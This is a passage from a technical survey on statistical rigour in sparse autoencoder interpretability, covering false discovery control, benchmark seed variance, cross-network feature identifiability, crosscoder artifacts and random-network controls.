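Instead of labelling every latent, a researcher may want to find the ones related to a concept, such as positive film reviews. Testing each of 16,384 latents at the 5% level would yield about

$$16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 820$$

false positives even if none were related to the concept. If 100 latents are truly related and the test finds 80 of them, more than 90% of the apparent discoveries will be false.

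The tests must also treat documents as the independent units. Suppose each document has one label and 100 tokens, with the same within-document correlation of 0.05 as earlier. If a test treats the tokens as independent, an unrelated latent will appear significant about 42% of the time instead of 5%, giving about 6,900 false positives.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but requires a p-value of about 0.000003 and will miss weak effects. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. If $R$ is the number of latents selected and $V$ the number selected wrongly, the rate is

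$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right].$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a target $q$. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{M},$$

and selects the first $k$ latents. If it selects 200 of 16,384 with $q = 0.1$, the cut-off is about 0.0012. If all the latents were unrelated, about 20 would have p-values that small, which is 10% of 200. The guarantee requires independent p-values or a certain kind of positive dependence, and latents can be correlated in other ways. A stricter version that allows any dependence divides $q$ by about 10 for this many tests.

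Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, which control the false discovery rate without p-values. The method creates a synthetic copy of each latent that preserves its correlations with the other latents, but contains no additional information about the label. A logistic regression on both sets gives latent $j$ a weight $\beta_j$ and its copy a weight $\tilde\beta_j$, and the statistic is

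$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

For an unrelated latent, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and selected 129 at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

He concludes that about a quarter of these latents carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The selection doesn't show that about the rest, because a latent may go unselected when its effect is weak or when another latent already supplies the same information. The claim about the selected quarter depends on a Gaussian model of the latents, which fits poorly when many activations are exactly zero. Even if the model is right, the 10% false discovery rate is an average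 over repeated studies, so more than 13 of these 129 selections could be false.

### Separate documents for selection and testing

If a researcher chooses a latent because it did well in a sample, its performance in that sample is a biased estimate of how well it does in general. Suppose the researcher correlates 16,384 latents with a label in 200 documents, and none of the latents is related to the label. The largest correlation will typically be about 0.3 in absolute value, and an ordinary significance test of that latent alone would give a p-value below 0.0001. In new documents, the latent's expected correlation with the label is zero.

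The simplest solution is to split the documents before looking at the labels, using one part to choose the latents and settings and the other to test them once. If the first part produces 50 candidates, the correction in the second part needs to cover only 50 tests. Splitting leaves a smaller sample for each step. Selective inference, which Maleki and colleagues list among the modern tools for quantifying uncertainty, can sometimes use the same data for both steps by accounting for how the selection was made.

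Researchers should write labels using one set of documents and score them on another, just as they fit and test probes on separate documents, and they should remove near-duplicates. They can safely choose latents by firing rate alone before a test about sentiment, because that choice doesn't use the sentiment labels, but the results apply only to latents with similar firing rates.

### Benchmark scores and random seeds

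Benchmarks combine many of these choices into one score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured how much the score changes when only the evaluation's random seed changes. He ran tests from SAEBench five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | What it measures | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
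|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | Changing one attribute without changing others | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | Detecting concepts in 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic labels | Predicting where latents fire | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | Detecting concepts in 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Removing a misleading correlation | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
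| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Removing one concept selectively | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The standard deviation ranges from about 0.2% of the mean for the first two tests to 23% for the last. With ten latents instead of 50, targeted probe perturbation had a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference was larger than the mean score.

To derive the last column, suppose two SAEs each have one score, and each score has standard deviation $\sigma$. Their difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$. Chanin estimates $\sigma$ by the standard deviation $s$ of five runs, so the 95% threshold uses a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom:

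$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\, s\sqrt2 = 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

With five runs, the true value of $s$ could be between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate. Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about $2.3s$ for three evaluations and $1.5s$ for five, although the paper states $1.6s$ and $1.0s$.

These thresholds change how we should read some earlier results. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from reproducible features, and it scored 0.011 lower than an ordinary one at removing misleading correlations. If their SAEs were as noisy as this one, that drop is well within the noise. The gain of 0.032 in automatic descriptions is about twice the threshold. But the noise varies between SAEs, by a factor of about two for some tests, so careful comparisons need their own repeated evaluations.

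Some of the noise in label scores comes from scoring a different random sample of 1,000 latents in each run. Using the same latents every time reduced the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002 on this SAE, but made little difference on three others. The average then describes those latents rather than the whole dictionary.

### What reseeding leaves out

All five evaluations used the same trained SAE, so their spread excludes variation between training runs. It also excludes any error shared by all five evaluations, such as a bias in the judge or an unrepresentative corpus. A difference of 0.02 in label scores may therefore be reliable evidence that one particular SAE scores higher than another on this test, but only weak evidence about which training method is better.

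Chanin examined this with four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three seeds and tested at ten points during training. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL disentanglement and two versions of sae-probes. On several of the remaining measures, including spurious correlation removal with ten latents, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds.

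To compare two training methods, let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation between evaluations of one SAE. With $R$ training runs per method and $S$ evaluations of each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{S}\right)}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is $\sigma_E = 0.004$ across evaluations, as for label scores, and $\sigma_T = 0.010$ across training runs. With one training run and one evaluation per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.015. Evaluating each SAE five times reduces it only to 0.014, while training five SAEs per method and evaluating each once reduces it to 0.007.

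## Comparing and pooling features across networks

Training more SAEs on the same activations reduces uncertainty about only that network. To claim that language models in general represent a concept, a researcher has to find the corresponding feature in separately trained networks. Coordinate 12 of one network has no particular relation to coordinate 12 of another, so the cosine scores used to match atoms between SAEs trained with different seeds do not work across networks. A comparison has to rely on properties that two networks trained on the same task can be expected to share.

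### What identical outputs determine

In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector $h$ by an output matrix $W$, which has one row $w_y$ for each token $y$. The results are scores called logits, which the model converts into probabilities. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh,$$

so a network with final representation $Ah$ and output matrix $WA^{-1}$ makes exactly the same predictions. At best, then, the predictions determine the final representation up to a linear map.

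Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that they do determine it this far under a mild condition. Suppose two networks with $d$-dimensional representations $h$ and $h'$ give every token the same probability after every text $x$. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of tokens $a$ and $b$ is $(w_a - w_b)^\top h(x)$, so

$$(w_a - w_b)^\top h(x) = (w'_a - w'_b)^\top h'(x).$$

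Take $d$ pairs of tokens and put the differences into the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$. If both matrices are invertible, then

$$h'(x) = A\,h(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top,$$

with the same $A$ for every text. The condition, known as diversity, requires at least $d+1$ tokens whose output vectors vary in all $d$ directions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so it has more than enough. The theorem is about statistical identifiability. As *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out, it relates two learned representations to each other, and not to the factors that generated the data.

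A linear map can change angles. For example, the shear

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

leaves $(1,0)$ where it is and sends $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$. Two features at right angles in one network therefore have a cosine of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ in the other, although both networks make the same predictions.

| Quantity in the first network | Counterpart in the second | What stays the same |
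|---|---|---|
| Atom or difference of means, $v$ | $Av$ | Parallel vectors stay parallel |
| Sparse code of an activation | The same code, with atoms $AD_j$ | Which atoms are active |
| Weights of a linear classifier, $w$ | $(A^\top)^{-1}w$ | The classifier's output |
| Sensitivity to a concept, gradient times $v$ | The same number | Its sign and size |
| Cosine between two atoms | A different number | Nothing in general |
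| Squared reconstruction error | A different number | Only whether it is zero |

SAE training minimises the error in the last row. In the sheared network, an error along what was $(0,1)$ counts twice as much as before. SAEs trained the same way on the two networks can therefore learn different dictionaries, even though every exact sparse code for one network is also a sparse code for the other.

### Linear properties that networks share

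Networks often differ in dimension, and some don't meet the diversity condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to both cases. Suppose a network has a three-dimensional final representation $h$, but the differences between its output vectors all lie in a plane. The component of $h$ perpendicular to that plane has no effect on the predictions. A second network with the same predictions can distort that component in any way, or lack it. The two networks' representations must match, up to a linear map, only in the part that affects the predictions.

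Some linear properties hold either in every network with the same predictions or in none. Suppose that appending the question "Is the text written in English?" multiplies any text's representation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, at least in the directions that distinguish the answers. A linear probe on the original text's representation can then reproduce the network's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Marconato and colleagues prove that every network with the same predictions shares this property, provided the property involves only the part of the representation that affects predictions.

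Parallel directions are less secure. In many language models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects predictions, Marconato and colleagues show that this happens exactly when

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid x)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid x)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid x)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid x)}$$

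for some fixed nonzero $\beta$ and every text $x$. A researcher could check this from the outputs alone. Outside that part, the theorem allows two networks to differ, yet researchers regularly see parallel differences in the full space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent networks over others.

Their theorem applies to networks with the same vocabulary and exactly the same predictions. Real networks' predictions differ at least slightly, and near-equality is a much weaker condition.

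### Similar outputs from different representations

Suppose one network gives an unlikely token a probability of $10^{-6}$ and another gives it $10^{-9}$. The log ratio of its probability to a common token's then differs by 6.9 between the networks, a large discrepancy in the equation that linear identifiability relies on. But it adds only about 0.000006 to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions, because the divergence weights each token by its probability. Training on next-token prediction therefore does almost nothing to reduce such differences.

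*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two classifiers can make nearly identical predictions while their representations remain dissimilar. The proof starts with a classifier whose output vectors all have length $\rho$, and in which each input's representation lies closest to the output vector for that input's label. A second classifier assigns the same output vectors to different labels and moves each input's representation along with its label. The "truck" cluster might then lie next to "ship" in one classifier and next to "horse" in the other. As $\rho$ grows, both classifiers put nearly all the probability on the same label, so their predictions converge, but the two arrangements stay as different as before.

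In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001, on a scale where 0 means two representations have no linear relation and 1 means a linear map relates them exactly.

A similar rearrangement occurred in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem because the classifiers did not make similar predictions. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than anywhere in the simulation. Their representations also had only two dimensions for ten classes, which leaves many ways to arrange the clusters.

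Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between predictions, based on how much the differences in log probability vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between $M$-dimensional representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$. With 768 dimensions, this bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00065, and even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 classifiers had distances too large for it to be informative. In experiments on synthetic data, however, networks with different seeds made closer predictions and learned more similar representations as their layers were widened from 16 to 256 units.

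### Intermediate layers and ICA

Researchers usually train SAEs on a middle layer, where these results don't apply because later layers transform the activations nonlinearly. Nelson and colleagues prove a result for such layers. Split a network into an encoder $f$, which produces the layer's activations, and the remaining layers $g$. If training determines the outputs $g(f(x))$, and $g$ stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, then the activations from any two perfect solutions agree up to a rigid transformation and an error of at most

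$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the network's weights. If $g$ nearly preserves distances and the outputs are the same, the distances between activations must be nearly the same in both networks. Two clouds of points with the same distances differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift.

The bound weakens quickly, and at $L = 0.1$ the square root is already 0.46. It is also doubtful that the later layers of a language model preserve distances, because two texts with the same next word can have very different activations in the middle of the network. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to test, and argue that common training techniques such as weight decay push networks towards satisfying it. In small autoencoders for handwritten digits, where they could control how much the decoder distorted distances, less distortion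 made independently trained representations agree better but made the reconstructions worse.

To compare individual directions, we have to remove the remaining linear map or rotation. One way begins by whitening each network's activations, which means rescaling them to have the identity matrix as their covariance. If the activations in one network have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, those in the other are $x' = Ax$ with covariance $A\Sigma A^\top$. After whitening,

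$$\tilde x' = Q\tilde x, \qquad Q = (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1/2}A\,\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad QQ^\top = I,$$

so only a rotation or reflection separates them. Cosines between atoms computed in the whitened spaces therefore agree between the networks, although they can differ from the cosines in either original space. If the ICA axes are unique, applying ICA then gives both networks the same ones, apart from order and sign. Nelson and colleagues prove that a small initial mismatch leads to only a small mismatch after ICA, with constants that depend on the covariance and on the measure of non-Gaussianity that ICA uses.

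They tested this on the two copies of Pythia-160M mentioned earlier and on three other pairs of networks, again measuring the mismatch as a fraction of the space's diameter. Computing the best rigid transformation requires knowing which activations in the two networks come from the same input. ICA finds its axes without that information and uses it only afterwards, to match the axes between networks. The last column shows how far ICA closed the gap between reordering and the best rigid transformation.

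| Pair of networks | Reordering and flipping | ICA | Best rigid transformation | Share of the gap that ICA closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two training runs | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 38% |
| ResNet-18, two training runs | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |

ICA helped least on the language model. The Pythia and ResNet activations came from the layer just before the output, so these results don't test the theorem about middle layers. The researchers also fitted and scored each alignment on the same activations, which makes flexible alignments look better than they are. A linear regression from one set of 768-dimensional vectors to another explains about half the variance on 1,536 examples even if the two sets are unrelated. As with probes, researchers should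 fit the map and measure its error on separate documents.

Two further experiments suggest that the ICA axes can be meaningful as well as repeatable. The first used four image datasets with known factors, such as an object's colour or position. Applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score for how exclusively each latent variable tracked one factor from 0.39 to 0.65, but on the dataset of real robot images the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. In the second, Nelson and colleagues used a network for microscope images to predict whether an experimenter had altered a particular gene in the cells, and tested the predictions on new batches of cells. For all six genes, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was 0.004–0.025 higher with ICA than with whitening alone. Random rotations of the whitened activations always did worse than ICA. The choice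 of axes matters here because the classifier consisted of decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time.

ICA can't replace an SAE under superposition, but it can provide common coordinates in which to compare two SAE dictionaries.

### Matching latents by their activations

A simpler comparison uses the latents' activations instead of coordinates. A researcher runs the same texts through both networks, records how strongly each latent fires on each token, and pairs the latents whose activations are most correlated. If one network's activations are a linear transformation of the other's, corresponding atoms have the same coefficients up to scale, which correlation ignores. When the networks split text into different tokens, the researcher can compare activations at the ends of words.

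Matching rare latents takes a lot of text, and feature splitting can cause false mismatches. If one dictionary has a latent for French and the other has separate latents for French news and French fiction, neither narrow latent correlates perfectly with the broad one. Predicting each latent from a small group of latents in the other network handles splitting better than one-to-one matching.

A high correlation shows that two latents respond to the same inputs. That can happen because both networks learned the same concept, or just because both received the same word.

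### One dictionary for several networks

Instead of matching dictionaries afterwards, researchers can learn them together. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a single code $z$ for each input and a separate decoder for each network $m$:

$$\hat x^{(m)} = D^{(m)}z + c^{(m)}.$$

Latent $j$ then has an atom $D_j^{(m)}$ in every network, so no separate alignment step is necessary. These atoms can point in unrelated directions and have different dimensions.

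Assuming a common code weakens the evidence that the networks share features, because training fits the best common code available. Suppose network A has a feature for French text, while network B has one only for French legal text, which makes up 40% of the French text. If a shared latent fires at strength 1 on all French text, the atom for B that minimises the squared error is 0.4 times B's direction for French legal text. The latent then looks like a common feature that is weaker in B, although the two networks represent different concepts.

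A stronger test computes the code from one network alone and measures how well it predicts another network's activations on new text. Even good predictions provide little evidence about individual atoms, because if a linear map relates the two networks, every direction in one has a counterpart in the other, even a random one. Evidence for a particular set of features comes from fitting a sparse dictionary to each network separately and finding that the dictionaries contain corresponding directions.

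### Shared features that look specific to one network

Crosscoders use a similar design, mostly to find differences. A common application compares a base model, trained only to predict text, with the chat model that further training (fine-tuning) turned it into. The crosscoder reads the activations of both, computes one code $f$, and gives each latent $j$ two atoms, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. The original version, from 2024, adds the penalty

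$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

to the reconstruction error. Researchers then compare the lengths of the atoms:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right).$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared latent. A value above 0.9 means the base atom is close to zero, which earlier work took as a sign that fine-tuning had introduced the concept.

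In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed two ways the penalty can produce such latents even when the concept exists in both models.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak base atom. Consider a single latent that always fires at strength 1 and whose concept contributes a vector of length $a$ to a model's activations. The best length $r$ for that model's atom minimises $(a-r)^2 + \lambda r$, so

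$$r = \max(0,\ a - \lambda/2).$$

If $\lambda = 0.6$ and a concept has $a = 1$ in the chat model and $a = 0.25$ in the base model, its fitted atoms have lengths 0.7 and 0. The estimated $\Delta$ is then 1 instead of the true 0.875.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. One shared latent at strength $f$ adds $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ to the sparsity penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always fire together at that strength add the same amount, $f\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + f\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$. Both versions also reconstruct the two models' activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

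To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a supposedly chat-only direction appears in the base model's activations. They find the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}\top}h^{\text{base}}(x)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\sum_x f_j(x)^2}.$$

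Dividing the base model's value by the chat model's gives a ratio near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the reconstructed and unreconstructed parts of the activations separates the two errors. After complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the unreconstructed part of the base model's activations, while after latent decoupling it appears in the reconstructed part, because other latents supplied it.

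The study trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with about 100 active latents per input. The version with the penalty labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only. Most of these showed at least one of the two errors, and many appeared in the base reconstruction about as strongly as latents labelled as shared. Crosscoders trained independently by another group showed similar effects.

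Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK addresses both errors. Without a penalty on length, there is no pressure to shrink a useful base atom to zero. The limit on active latents also discourages decoupled pairs, because a pair uses two of the available places and a shared latent uses one. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer latents labelled chat-only, but more of them were actually specific to the chat model, and it showed almost no sign of either error. The chat-specific latents included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

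The ratio test relies on the two models having similar coordinates, which is reasonable after fine-tuning but not for networks trained from scratch. There, $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ has no meaning in the other network. A researcher could instead estimate the latent's direction in the other network from its activations $h'$, after subtracting their mean:

$$v_j = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\,h'(x)}{\sum_x f_j(x)^2}.$$

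This direction also includes contributions from any correlated concepts, as happens with feature hedging in a small SAE, so a nonzero $v_j$ doesn't prove that the other network represents the same concept.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose a researcher takes a feature from an SAE on one network and uses correlations on shared text to look for it in ten SAEs on each of three other networks. The feature has a match in 10 of the SAEs on the first network, 9 on the second and 1 on the third. Pooling all 30 SAEs gives a match rate of 0.67 with a standard error of 0.09, but this treats SAEs on the same network as independent evidence about other networks. Treating networks as the units gives the same rate with a standard error of 0.28, and three networks are too few to say whether a fourth would have the feature.

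A hierarchical model separates the two kinds of variation. This is standard statistics, borrowed from fields that combine results from several hospitals or schools. Let $y_{ms}$ be the highest correlation between the original feature and any latent in SAE $s$ on network $m$:

$$y_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_{ms}, \qquad a_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2), \qquad b_{ms} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over networks, $\tau$ measures how much networks differ and $\sigma$ measures how much SAE seeds differ within a network. (Correlations can't exceed 1, so when many are close to 1, a transformed scale fits better.) With $M$ networks and $S$ SAEs on each, the average score has variance

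$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MS}.$$

Suppose $\tau = 0.10$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, and the budget allows 20 SAEs. The standard error of the average is 0.072 with ten SAEs on each of two networks and 0.034 with two SAEs on each of ten networks. Even when the average is precise, the expected score of a new network varies around it with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

The model also improves estimates for individual networks by pulling each one towards the overall average. The weight on a network's own mean is

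$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/S}.$$

If a single SAE on a network scores 0.90 and the average over networks is 0.60, the estimate for that network is 0.84 when $\tau = 0.10$. If networks hardly differ, with $\tau = 0.02$, the estimate is 0.64, because most of the 0.30 gap is probably due to the seed. Two or three networks are too few to estimate $\tau$ well, so the result then depends heavily on the prior for $\tau$.

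Whether networks count as independent depends on the population the claim is about. Copies of Pythia that differ only in their seeds are independent draws from the networks that this training procedure could produce. They aren't independent evidence about language models in general, because they share an architecture and a training corpus, and a feature may recur only because the corpus contains a particular kind of web page. If the scores of ten networks have a correlation of 0.5 for this reason, then by the same formula as for tokens from one document, they carry as much information as

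$$\frac{10}{1 + 9\times 0.5} \approx 1.8$$

independent networks, and adding more of the same kind could never raise this above 2. A base model and its chat version overlap even more, since one began as a copy of the other.

A researcher can add a term $c_k$ to the hierarchical model for the effect of training corpus $k$. But if every network in the study used the same corpus, the scores depend on $\mu$ and $c_k$ only through their sum, and adding more networks or seeds trained on that corpus cannot separate the two terms. Estimating the effect of the corpus requires networks trained on different corpora.

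## Testing against random and synthetic controls

Comparing trained networks can't show whether a feature was already in the text they process. Researchers test this with a control, running the same analysis on something that lacks the structure they claim to have found. They can also check whether the method finds known features by analysing artificial activations that contain them.

### What each control rules out

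| Control | What the researcher changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Redraws every weight in the network | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random layers | Redraws everything except the trained token vectors | Do the layers add anything to the token vectors? |
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the labels to texts at random | Would the method find as much for meaningless labels? |
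| Rotated representation | Multiplies the activations by a random rotation | Are the individual neurons special, or would any axes do? |
| Frozen dictionary | Holds the SAE's atoms or encoder weights at random values | Does the score depend on learning those weights? |
| Synthetic activations | Replaces the network with a mixture of known features | Does the method recover features that exist? |

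These controls aren't interchangeable. Suppose a probe detects sentiment with 80% accuracy, and its accuracy falls to 50% when the labels are shuffled. (If each label belongs to a whole document, the researcher should shuffle documents instead of tokens, for the same reason as in the bootstrap.) The drop rules out overfitting, but the same probe might reach 78% on a network with random weights. Rotating the activations doesn't test such a probe, because a linear classifier with a squared penalty is equally accurate on rotated activations. Rotation does test claims about single neurons. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT showed patterns about as often as neurons did.

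### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the photographs' emotional content, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this mistake with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averaged each sentence's activations and tested whether the principal components of each layer correlated with sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, though the researchers don't expect them to remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

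A linear probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, and no correction removes that result. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average activation depends on which words a review contains. The probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" are usually negative, so it does decode sentiment, but from information that the network only passes along from its input.

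The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained network, such as probe accuracy, and let $T_1,\dots,T_B$ be the scores from repeating the whole analysis on $B$ random networks. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 84% on the trained network and between 71% and 79% on 20 random ones. No random network reaches 84%, so

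$$\hat p = \frac{1+0}{20+1} \approx 0.048.$$

The p-value can't be zero, because if the trained network were no different from the 20 random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. If one random network had scored 85%, the p-value would have been $2/21 \approx 0.095$, so with 20 draws the trained network has to beat all 20 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

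Testing many layers or latents takes more draws. With 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most $0.05/12$, which takes at least 239 random networks. With 16,384 latents, it takes about 328,000. An approach that needs fewer draws is to record the best layer's score in each network and compare the trained network's best score with those of the random networks. This is a single test, so 20 draws are again enough.

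A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. If all 20 random networks scored between 78.9% and 79.1%, a trained score of 79.5% would also give a p-value of 0.048, although training had added only about half a percentage point. The researcher should report that difference along with the p-value.

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. Word choice alone reveals much of a review's sentiment and leaves the network little to add, so this result doesn't prove that BERT ignores sentiment. On parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

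The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using activations from Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and activations after the random layers still explained 38%. The trained layers improved on this only slightly, but by the end of the network the gap between the trained and random networks was about 25 times the standard deviation among random networks. The trained layers therefore add spatial information, though much of it was already in the token vectors.

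### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights control to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

- one with every weight redrawn, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
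- one with the weights redrawn in the same way, except for the token vectors;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token, which removes even the identity of the words.

A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels with the fuzzing test. On the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained network overlapped with those for all three random networks, while the version with random token vectors scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. This fits a 2023 result in which label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The scores are therefore worst at separating trained from random networks in the larger models, which researchers most want to interpret.

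Many of the high scores were probably deserved. A latent that fires only on the word "of" is easy to label correctly, and a random network preserves enough of a word's identity for an SAE to learn such latents. Heap and colleagues measured how far each latent depends on particular tokens. If $q_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

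$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t.$$

The entropy of a latent's token distribution is 0 if the latent fires on one token and about 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth. High entropy alone doesn't show that training produced a latent, because latents from the control with random token vectors also had high entropy but didn't have good labels. High entropy together with an accurate label is better evidence than either alone.

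Reappearance across seeds separates trained from random networks too, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when almost no latents were stable on a random GPT-2.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs with both synthetic activations and frozen dictionaries. For the synthetic test, they represented 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. The best match by chance would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4.

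| Setting | SAE | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies | TopK | Not stated | 99.9% |
| | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 67% | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| Uneven frequencies | TopK | About 71% | 43% |
| | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 71% | 7–9% |

In the uneven setting, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three samples per million, and the SAEs recovered almost only the common ones. With frequencies spread this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore capture most of what is active in a typical sample while missing most of the dictionary, so the 7–9% recovery rate is less poor than it sounds. It is still the relevant figure for someone searching for a rare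 feature.

The contrast between TopK and BatchTopK is puzzling, because the two differ only in whether the number of active latents may vary between samples. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. Or the other three SAEs may have trained badly with these settings. The data contain no noise, so the true atoms and codes would explain 100% of the variance, far more than 71%. But on real activations nobody knows the attainable maximum, so a researcher might well accept 71%.

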